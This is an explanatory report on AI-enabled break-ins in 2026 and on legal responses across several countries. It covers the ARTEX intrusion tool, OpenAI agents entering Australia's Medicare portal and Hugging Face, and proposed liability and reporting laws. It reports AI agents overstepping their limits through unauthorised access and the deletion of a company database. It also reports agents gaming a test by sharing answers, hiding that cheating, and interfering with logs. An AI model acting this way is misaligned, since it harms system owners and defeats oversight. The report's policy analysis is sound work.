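Attacks of this kind rose sharply in autumn 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), though it considered the attacks faster and cheaper rather than new in kind. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised-access breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, about an eightfold increase in the daily rate. Observers suspect that many of these breaches involved AI, but the count covers unauthorised access of every kind.

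On 5 December the FBI issued a public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The warning described campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police. The attackers used a program called ARTEX and similar tools to automate most of an intrusion, from studying a network to copying its data.

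ARTEX is an open-source program for testing a network's defences. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that criminals were misusing it within weeks of its release in July, but that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The program disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A survey of the internet up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers, but removing the original copy didn't stop the program from spreading.

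One such attack targeted a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, told a US Senate hearing that an AI system had pointed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and had rapidly tried thousands of passwords. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the attempt failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords.

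Ordinary hacking law fits this case well because the attacker meant to get into the utility's network. It makes little difference that software worked out some of the steps. Most countries now have a suitable offence, which the Philippines lacked at the time of the Love Bug.

Finding the attacker is harder. The FBI published internet addresses used by attackers, but cautioned that cloud companies reassign addresses, so one of them may now belong to an innocent customer. It also listed signs of automated attacks, such as very rapid decisions and repeated naming patterns. These can help a victim recognise the tool, but thousands of people may be using it. A hacker who lets an agent write his emails may also avoid mistakes like that of Alexey Ivanov, who signed his own name.

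Suspects are no easier to arrest than before. The FBI named no suspects and announced no arrests or charges with its warning (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The lack of arrests is unsurprising about two months into the campaigns, since the German police needed four years to arrest suspects in the trading fraud. But the attackers can strike many more targets in the meantime.

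### An agent in the Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and publishes Medicare statistics on a website. In June 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was training and testing an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model had difficulty finding the figure and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take".

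Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct the events. Early on 19 June, after failing to reach non-public data at another health agency, OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

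| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff see the email | 35½ hours |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 4 days |
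| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials know | 4 days |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 4 days |

The Australian prime minister's office learned of the break-in after 92 days. OpenAI accounted for the first 83 days of the delay, and the government for the other nine. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in among what it described as "billions" of training and evaluation runs, then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling Australia.

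Services Australia started fixing the portal on 14 September. If OpenAI had sent its email the day after its security team recorded the incident, the repair could have started about four weeks sooner. The agent had long since finished by then, but an earlier repair could have reduced the time anyone else had to get in the same way.

OpenAI said it had waited to investigate and give Australia a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). In its statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the access and for its response. The wait did not produce a reliable account. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. A brief warning in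 August might have contained the same mistake, but OpenAI would have had more time to correct it.

The email also went to an address where the public can report security problems, and staff found it during a daily check. They seem to have treated it as an ordinary vulnerability report. That was reasonable for the people who had to repair the website, but it did not alert the rest of the government.

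OpenAI's statement covered three other Australian bodies:

- **The New South Wales crime statistics bureau:** a model obtained settings and operational logs through a public crime map.
- **The Victorian health department:** agents retrieved settings and overall survey results, and it is unclear how much of this was meant to be public.
- **The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare:** agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public, and failed in separate attempts to get past access controls.

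OpenAI did not think the last of these met its own standard for disclosure. Lawmakers who require companies to report break-ins will have to decide whether cases like it must be reported, and whether failed attempts count.

### What Australia's review recommended

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the case, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It also criticised the government. Australia had good procedures for malicious attacks, but had not designed them to recognise a new kind of incident. Officials were unsure whether this one was new, so the government did not consider the wider consequences early on. The review called for technical agencies to share information more readily with the National Cyber Security Coordinator,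 who learned of the break-in only after nine days.

The review also recommended that the government consider making AI companies report safety incidents by a fixed deadline, and that it explore legal protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's existing limits on how officials may use cyber incident reports. These proposals conflict if the government also wants to punish the company, because a developer that expects its report to become the main evidence against it has a reason to write as little as possible. One compromise would be to bar prosecutors from using the report but let them use evidence they gather independently.

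On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations. It will create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). The legislation is due in 2027. OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting. A parliamentary inquiry wants to go further and place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report what they find, according to *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (Xinhua, 2026).

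OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare portal. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes a new offence that the review asked the Attorney-General's Department to consider for future cases. A developer would be guilty if its model did harm that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

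Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone wanted the break-in, so most trials would probably depend on what counts as a reasonable step. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and given models saved copies of web pages instead. It also said that its current monitoring would have detected the activity in Australia and alerted staff. In a similar case, a prosecutor could argue that the company should have taken such precautions from the start. The company could reply that it had no reason to expect the problem, but each new incident makes that harder to argue.

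Australia would also have to enforce the offence against a company based in California. It could fine OpenAI's business in Australia, but it might not be able to extradite an executive for trial unless the United States had a similar crime, a requirement known as dual criminality. AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that the companies are too rich for fines to work, and favours criminal liability for the people in charge. That liability would be hard to impose on people who stay in the United States.

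### Other break-ins in 2026

In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told senators that around 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI had launched took part in the break-in. OpenAI confirmed the incident five days after Hugging Face made it public.

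In May, OpenAI agents had also taken over a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that OpenAI disclosed this only after outside researchers uncovered it. Anthropic, another American developer, disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems. Meta and Google have acknowledged that their models also broke into companies.

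Anthropic's incidents are closer to directed misuse than the Medicare case is, because they happened during cybersecurity exercises in which hacking was part of the task. They were still undirected, because nobody had asked the models to attack those outside organisations. But a prosecutor might find it easier to show carelessness, since anyone who asks software to hack a practice target should make sure that it can't reach a real one.

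### Is a break-in a crime if nobody intended it?

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department guidance requiring prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's staff had set a research question, and the company has no record of noticing the break-in until weeks later. Without evidence that somebody knew those facts on 19 June, a prosecutor would struggle to meet that test.

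Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a CFAA charge for such incidents under current law. He also doubted that amending the Act would necessarily help, because laws of this kind are supposed to treat all technologies alike. That problem seems manageable, since Congress could make it an offence to run any software with reckless disregard for the risk that it will enter other people's computers, whether or not the software uses AI.

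Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of OpenAI's incidents. The result, he said, would read like an indictment with a confession attached. The comparison shows that the agents did what a criminal hacker does. But an employee can know that a computer is off limits and decide to enter it anyway, and American law can often hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits as part of the job. The law does not treat an AI agent as a person whose guilt can pass to its employer.

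Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, focuses on what the company itself knew. The first developer whose agent broke into a computer could say it had not known this was possible, but Kajunju thinks that excuse no longer works after several such incidents.

The argument is weaker for the Medicare break-in than for later ones. That break-in came a month before the Hugging Face incident, and it is unclear whether OpenAI knew in June what its agents had done to the German wiki and RubyGems in May. Knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is also different from knowing that one is about to enter a particular portal without permission. A car manufacturer knows that some of its cars will kill people, but that doesn't make it guilty of murder. Repeated break-ins are better evidence of recklessness or negligence than of actual knowledge. If the law required actual knowledge, companies would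 have an incentive not to look closely at what their agents had been doing.

FBI director Kash Patel has taken a narrower view than Kajunju. He told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who created rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to AP's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). He added that it should not punish someone who lawfully created a model that a criminal later altered. His approach covers malicious developers and directed misuse, but not cases where nobody had a criminal purpose. By late September the FBI had not announced an investigation into any of the incidents.

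Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, says that under current law an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be liable. That would be an enforcement gap in the law itself. Australia can claim jurisdiction because the portal was there, and the United States can because OpenAI is American, but neither claim helps a prosecutor much without an offence that fits the agent's conduct.

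### Consumer protection and civil suits

A regulator may be able to act without proving that anyone intended a break-in. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company told customers that it tested its models in a sealed environment, but the models could reach the internet, that claim might be deceptive. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat agents as independent actors. That leaves responsibility with the companies behind them.

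In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. California, Alabama, Montana and a group of 15 other states have also asked OpenAI for information under their own consumer laws.

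These inquiries can uncover documents that the companies would otherwise keep private. But consumer law is poorly suited to punishing break-ins. Legislatures wrote it to catch companies that cheat their customers, and Services Australia was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the agent entered its portal. The more serious the harm to a stranger abroad, the more awkward it is for a regulator to base the case on what the company told its own users.

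A stranger can sue, and Weil thinks Hugging Face could plausibly claim that OpenAI was negligent for not containing and monitoring its agents better. But Hugging Face decided not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, cited a lack of resources and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power. The Australian government could afford a lawsuit, but the agent took mostly statistics and technical files, so the government's provable losses might be little more than the cost of investigating and repairing the portal.

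On 29 September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law over the Hugging Face incident. It asked for an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Such an order could also help foreign victims, because a California court can punish OpenAI for disobeying it even if the computer entered is in another country.

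OpenAI both developed and ran the agents in these cases, but responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. In April an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS was using an agent built by the coding company Cursor, which ran on a Claude model from Anthropic. If a car rental company in Spain had lost its bookings as a result, it might have had to work out which of the three American companies had been careless before it knew whom to sue. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can deal with many mistakes by agents, but that the questions are harder when delegation becomes loss of control.

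### Proposals to change American law

The White House has so far preferred liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents and repair the harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But the threat of a lawsuit will have little effect if current law doesn't make anyone liable.

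Several members of Congress want to change that. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill would amend the CFAA and let state attorneys general, as well as the federal one, bring cases, according to the fullest description of its terms, a Taiwanese report titled *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate measure, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

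| Proposal | Who could be liable | What a prosecutor or victim would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operator | The operator knew the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developer | The developer lacked reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
| Trahan draft | Developer | The agent caused the harm, even if the developer took reasonable care |
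| Australian "failure to prevent" offence | Developer | The model did harm and the developer did not take reasonable steps to prevent it |

A "should have known" standard would remove much of a company's incentive to avoid testing its model's hacking skills. A company that ran the test could hardly deny knowing about those skills, but it could still be liable for not knowing about them if it skipped the test.

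The Trahan draft would matter most when a careful developer still causes harm. Suppose a company seals off its test environment and hires outsiders to check it, but an agent gets out and does $2 million of damage to a hospital in Toronto. The company might owe nothing under the Hawley–Murphy bill, but it would have to pay under Trahan's draft, and the hospital would not need to work out what went wrong inside an American laboratory. The main objection is that a company already doing everything reasonable can reduce its liability only by running fewer tests, including useful ones. Ohm would reserve this strict liability for physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure, which seems a sensible place to start.

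A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would create security standards for companies to follow (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Judges in liability cases could also measure a developer's precautions against those standards.

### Incidents too small to report

California, New York and Illinois already require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". *Media Monitor* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare break-in injured nobody, and Albanese described its effect on personal privacy as minor. If Delangue's request for $100 million reflects the damage from the Hugging Face incident, even that incident reached only a tenth of the financial threshold.

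Painter testified that the agents in the Hugging Face case spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on their test, but for the rule on deception to apply, someone would have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. *MIT Technology Review* concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incidents.

A high threshold spares regulators from trivial reports, but it also means they learn about a dangerous weakness only after it has caused a disaster, when an earlier, harmless break-in could have warned them. A better test would be based on what an agent did, such as whether it got into a non-public system without permission. The Medicare portal break-in would meet that test even though the agent took nothing of great value. A report to California might still not reach Canberra, so victims abroad need a separate right to be told about the break-in.

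### Tracing agents and warning their victims

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A registry could help trace agents as well as certify them. In one possible design, the registry would give each developer a digital key, and the developer's agents would attach a signature and a random number to every request they sent to a website. The site could check the signature against a public list. If something went wrong, the site's owner could give the number to the developer, who would look up the agent's task and who had set it, much as police use a number plate to find a car's owner.

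The website need not be able to identify the user from the number. If the number changed with every task, sites also could not use it to track a person across the internet. But the developer could still connect each number to a customer, so a government could demand the names of everyone whose agents had read a banned newspaper. A court should have to approve such a demand, and the developer should delete its record of which customer had which number after a fixed period.

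Criminals could avoid the system easily. Attackers already label their traffic with words such as "authorized" and "security-scan", according to the FBI. A digital signature is much harder to fake than a label, but someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer can leave it out. Websites could turn away unsigned agents, but an attacker could then disguise his software as an ordinary browser. Even an honest developer's signature might not reach the website. OpenAI's agents reached the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare through other companies' browsing and download services, and the institute might have seen only those companies' details.

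Identifiers would therefore help more with tracing incidents that nobody directed than with catching criminals, and only after a victim had noticed something wrong. Services Australia learned of the incident from OpenAI's email, so it might not have noticed a signature on the agent's requests until September.

#### What developers should keep

A developer's own logs are more useful because they can show what the agent was asked to do as well as what it did. That is often the best evidence of whether a person directed the break-in. The logs can clear a company of deliberate hacking or show that its staff ignored a warning. For either purpose, the agent must not be able to tamper with them. Painter said the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to interfere with logs.

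Companies also have to keep logs long enough for incidents to be discovered. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, those from 19 June would have disappeared on 19 July, more than three weeks before the company recorded the incident. A six-month minimum would have preserved them until 19 December. A company with billions of runs to search also needs software that flags suspicious activity as it happens and a person who responds.

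Logs of customers' activity can contain medical questions, business secrets and private letters, so keeping them for a long time is risky. Logs from internal tests usually contain much less about real people. A law could require developers to keep complete records of their tests. For customers, they would record only the time, the account and the systems that an agent contacted, unless a court or an automatic warning gave them reason to save more. Criminals could still avoid these rules by running a downloaded model on their own computers.

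#### A duty to tell victims abroad

A notification law would have to specify what triggers the duty, how soon the company must act and whom it must tell. If a developer had 72 hours from the moment its staff recorded a probable break-in, OpenAI would have had to contact Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it did. The first notice could be short, naming the system, the date and what the agent seemed to have done, and the company could correct it later. It should go to both the system's owner and a national contact point that is open around the clock, so that the response isn't delayed if the owner doesn't read it.

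Companies would need a secure way to send the notice, because anyone who read it would learn how to find a weak system. They should also leave out the customer's name and instructions, which the victim's government should have to obtain through the usual legal channels. Otherwise a repressive state could use a supposed break-in to identify a critic.

Sending foreign governments too many notices could be almost as bad as sending too few. If a company reviewed two billion runs and its software flagged one in a million, staff would have 2,000 cases to examine. Requiring notice only when an agent has entered a non-public system, or come close to it, would spare foreign governments most of the false alarms.

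The hardest part is catching a company that stays silent, because victims who don't know about a break-in can't complain. The penalty for hiding an incident has to make up for the chance that nobody finds out. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a developer $5 million, and that outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering it if the developer doesn't disclose it. If they do discover it, the developer pays the $5 million anyway, plus the penalty. The penalty must exceed $20 million for silence to cost more on average than disclosure. If inspectors could read the logs and the chance of discovery rose to 50%, a penalty of just over $5 million would be enough.

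## How can a country enforce its rules on an AI model made elsewhere?

Australia had to deal with OpenAI because one of the company's agents entered an Australian computer. More often, a foreign model reaches a country because people there want to use it. Local officials may object to how it handles users' data or what it produces, but under the *Lotus* rule they may not search the developer's offices or seize its servers abroad. Their options depend largely on how the model reaches its users.

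The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Europeans could use it in three ways. They could use DeepSeek's app, which sent their questions to China, or a copy that an American company such as Microsoft ran in its own data centres. They could also download the model's trained parameters, known as weights, and run it on their own computers.

### Three forms of deployment

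| Form | Who can change or stop the model | Whom a regulator can reach | What may survive an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service hosted abroad | The developer | The developer's local staff and assets, if it has any; app stores and internet providers | Access through software that disguises the user's location |
| Model built into a local firm's product | The local firm, and the developer if it hosts the model | The local firm | The same model in other products |
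| Open-weight model | Anyone who runs a copy | Local companies that host or use it, and individual users | Every copy that people have downloaded |

A developer that hosts its own model can quickly change it for everyone or switch it off in one country. The regulator's problem is getting the developer to do either.

A country can enforce its rules much more easily against a local firm that uses the model than against the foreign developer. Suppose a bank in Madrid uses a Chinese model to assess loan applications. Spanish officials can inspect the bank's records, fine it or order it to stop, all without China's help. But the bank may know little about how the developer trained the model, so it may be unable to explain or fix a fault.

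When a model's weights are open, a country may have no company to approach. A student who runs a model on a laptop doesn't need the developer's permission or an internet connection.

### The foreign reach of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious attempt to regulate all three. The original text, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is. General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of tasks.

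The Act also applies to foreign providers and business users of an AI system if its output is used in the EU, a claim to jurisdiction based on effects. If a recruitment firm in Mumbai uses AI to rank candidates for an employer in Lyon, the Act can apply even though the system runs entirely in India. This output rule covers AI systems, not models, so it does not reach a developer that only offers a bare model outside the EU.

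A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the representative's duties. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required documents, keeps copies for ten years and gives them to the authorities on request. Officials can deal with the representative instead of the developer. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the AI Act, it must resign and tell the EU's AI Office why.

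Friedl (2025) notes that EU laws on data protection and online platforms also require foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, and that the AI Act requires the same of foreign providers of high-risk systems. A representative gives regulators someone to contact, but no access to the developer's money. The Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the developer, and the representative may be only a small consultancy. Developers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

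The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole charge of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the Office's supervision, with some exceptions, to systems that a company builds on its own group's model and systems inside very large online platforms. If a national authority asks the Office to act against one of these systems, the Office has four months to reply. A foreign company therefore deals with one large regulator instead of 27 smaller ones, but a slow response from the Office can delay enforcement across the EU.

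The July amendments also postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring software, until December 2027. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that high-risk systems inside regulated products have until August 2028 to comply. Most of the duties in the Lyon example therefore do not apply yet.

### The Commission's new powers

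On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce its risks, and restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Inspectors can ask for the weights, the source code and as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer stop logging their activity, so that it can't learn how they test its model.

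In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Before imposing a fine, it must tell the developer its findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For practices that the Act bans outright, the maximum for a large company is 7% or €35 million. Developers that released general-purpose models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

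The Commission first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent a "simple request for information". Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents model developers in the EU, found the request more complicated than that name suggests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some leading developers how they stop people or AI from stealing their models and how much access they give outside testers. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

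On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers should "get their house in order" and mentioned recalling models as a last resort. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. A month later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. By early December there were no reports of a fine.

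#### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these break-ins. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". An agent that escapes from a test does reach the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape fits that definition poorly.

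*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that developers of advanced models must manage risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the EU's AI Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market, and that lawyers have not agreed on how it applies before then. The Commission's reading is reasonable for a model that the developer later sells in Europe. It is harder to defend for an experimental model that never goes on sale, and regulators could not withdraw such a model from the market.

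Enforcement is also difficult because developers replace their models quickly. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and now uses a different one. He suggests that regulators could restrict models' internet access until the developer fixes the safety problem. That would help with replacement models as well as the original.

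The Commission also depends on developers to report incidents. It has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about the May incident involving RubyGems. The Commission could not yet impose fines in May, so this failure is weak evidence of whether the threat of a fine makes developers comply.

Staffing may matter as much as the law. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National authorities were less prepared. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight member states had named their main contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

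### Why some foreign companies obey

A company that can't be arrested still has reasons to follow an order. It may have money or staff in the country, and it may want to keep its customers there. As a rough guide, it will comply if:

**cost of complying < assets within reach + future profit from the country**

Suppose complying with a country's order would cost a company €80 million. If the company has €30 million in local bank accounts and expects €100 million in local profits, it will probably comply. If it has neither, it can ignore the order, even if the country raises the fine to €500 million. The company's reputation and whether its directors want to travel to the country also matter, but these are harder to value in euros.

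#### Clearview AI: large fines, few assets

Clearview AI, a company in New York, copies photographs of faces from the internet, including those of many Europeans, so that police can search them for a match. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete data on their countries' residents. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million.

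Clearview answered that it had no offices or customers in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. The Dutch authority acknowledged that earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct and said it would examine whether it could hold the directors personally liable. Personal liability could be more effective than another fine, because a director may want to travel to Europe, where it could be enforced.

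Regulators could penalize Clearview's local users. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using Clearview's service. Such fines discourage European police from searching the database, but they don't remove Europeans' photos from it.

In Britain the parties first argued over whether the law applied. The Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, but a tribunal overturned the decision the following year because it found that British data protection law did not cover the company's work for foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal disagreed, ruling that Clearview, as a private business, did not gain a foreign state's exemption by selling to that state. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider the rest of Clearview's appeal. More than three years after the fine, the Commissioner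 had won on prescriptive jurisdiction but still had no obvious way to collect the money in New York.

Clearview could not as easily ignore a lawsuit at home. In 2022 it settled a case under Illinois privacy law by agreeing to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies across the United States.

#### DeepSeek: an order aimed at an app

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

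DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before. That kept out many new users, but the website and already installed apps reportedly still worked. DeepSeek had no office in Italy for the authority to inspect. The authority's best leverage was that DeepSeek wanted to reach Italian users and that Apple and Google, both American companies, had a lot to lose in Europe.

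DeepSeek later became more cooperative. South Korea's privacy regulator also had the app removed from app stores in February 2025, and it returned in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. In January 2026, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot could produce false information.

The Italian order concerned data sent to China, so it had little to do with people who ran the downloaded model at home. The regulator could not control those copies, but they also didn't cause the particular harm it was worried about, because users' questions never left their computers.

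#### 4chan: a fine that no American court has to collect

Britain's dispute with 4chan, an American message board, raises the same problem as enforcing rules on a foreign AI model. Britain's Online Safety Act applies to foreign websites with many British users. In 2025 the communications regulator, Ofcom, asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and got no satisfactory answer. In October it fined the site £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 it imposed further fines of £520,000, mostly for failing to check users' ages.

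4chan's lawyer said the site would not pay. In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They asked the court to declare that Ofcom's demands violated the constitutional right to free speech and had no force in the United States. Ofcom argued that it was immune from the suit because it was a public body of a foreign state.

The site could stay online even if it lost that case. American courts don't collect foreign governments' fines, as the judges in the Yahoo case recognised, so Ofcom would have to act in Britain. The Online Safety Act lets it ask a British court to make internet providers block a site, or to make payment and advertising companies stop serving it. Blocking would protect most British children from the site without American help, though a determined teenager could get around the block.

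Several small foreign file-sharing sites blocked British visitors after Ofcom began investigating them. Ofcom then had less reason to pursue them, and their British users lost the service.

#### Grok: pressure from many countries at once

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

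| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Order or action | Leverage | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's technology ministry | Told X to remove the images and report within 72 hours | X's legal protection for users' posts | X blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted some 600 accounts |
| 10–16 January | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Blocked Grok | Local internet providers | All three restored access by 1 February, after assurances from X |
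| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened an investigation of X | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and blocking | X announced new limits two days later; the investigation continued |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation of X under its platform law | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | X remained under investigation |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors | Searched X's French office and summoned Musk | Local premises and staff | The search went ahead; the interview was voluntary |

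On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing and would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. The announcement came within days of the first national blocks, much faster than in any of the Clearview cases. X was also facing public anger and an investigation in California, so it is impossible to say which government prompted the change.

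The restrictions were also incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards found that it still altered most of their photographs, even when they said the person pictured had not agreed. A promise to change a model therefore needs checking, which a regulator can do from its own office by entering the same requests.

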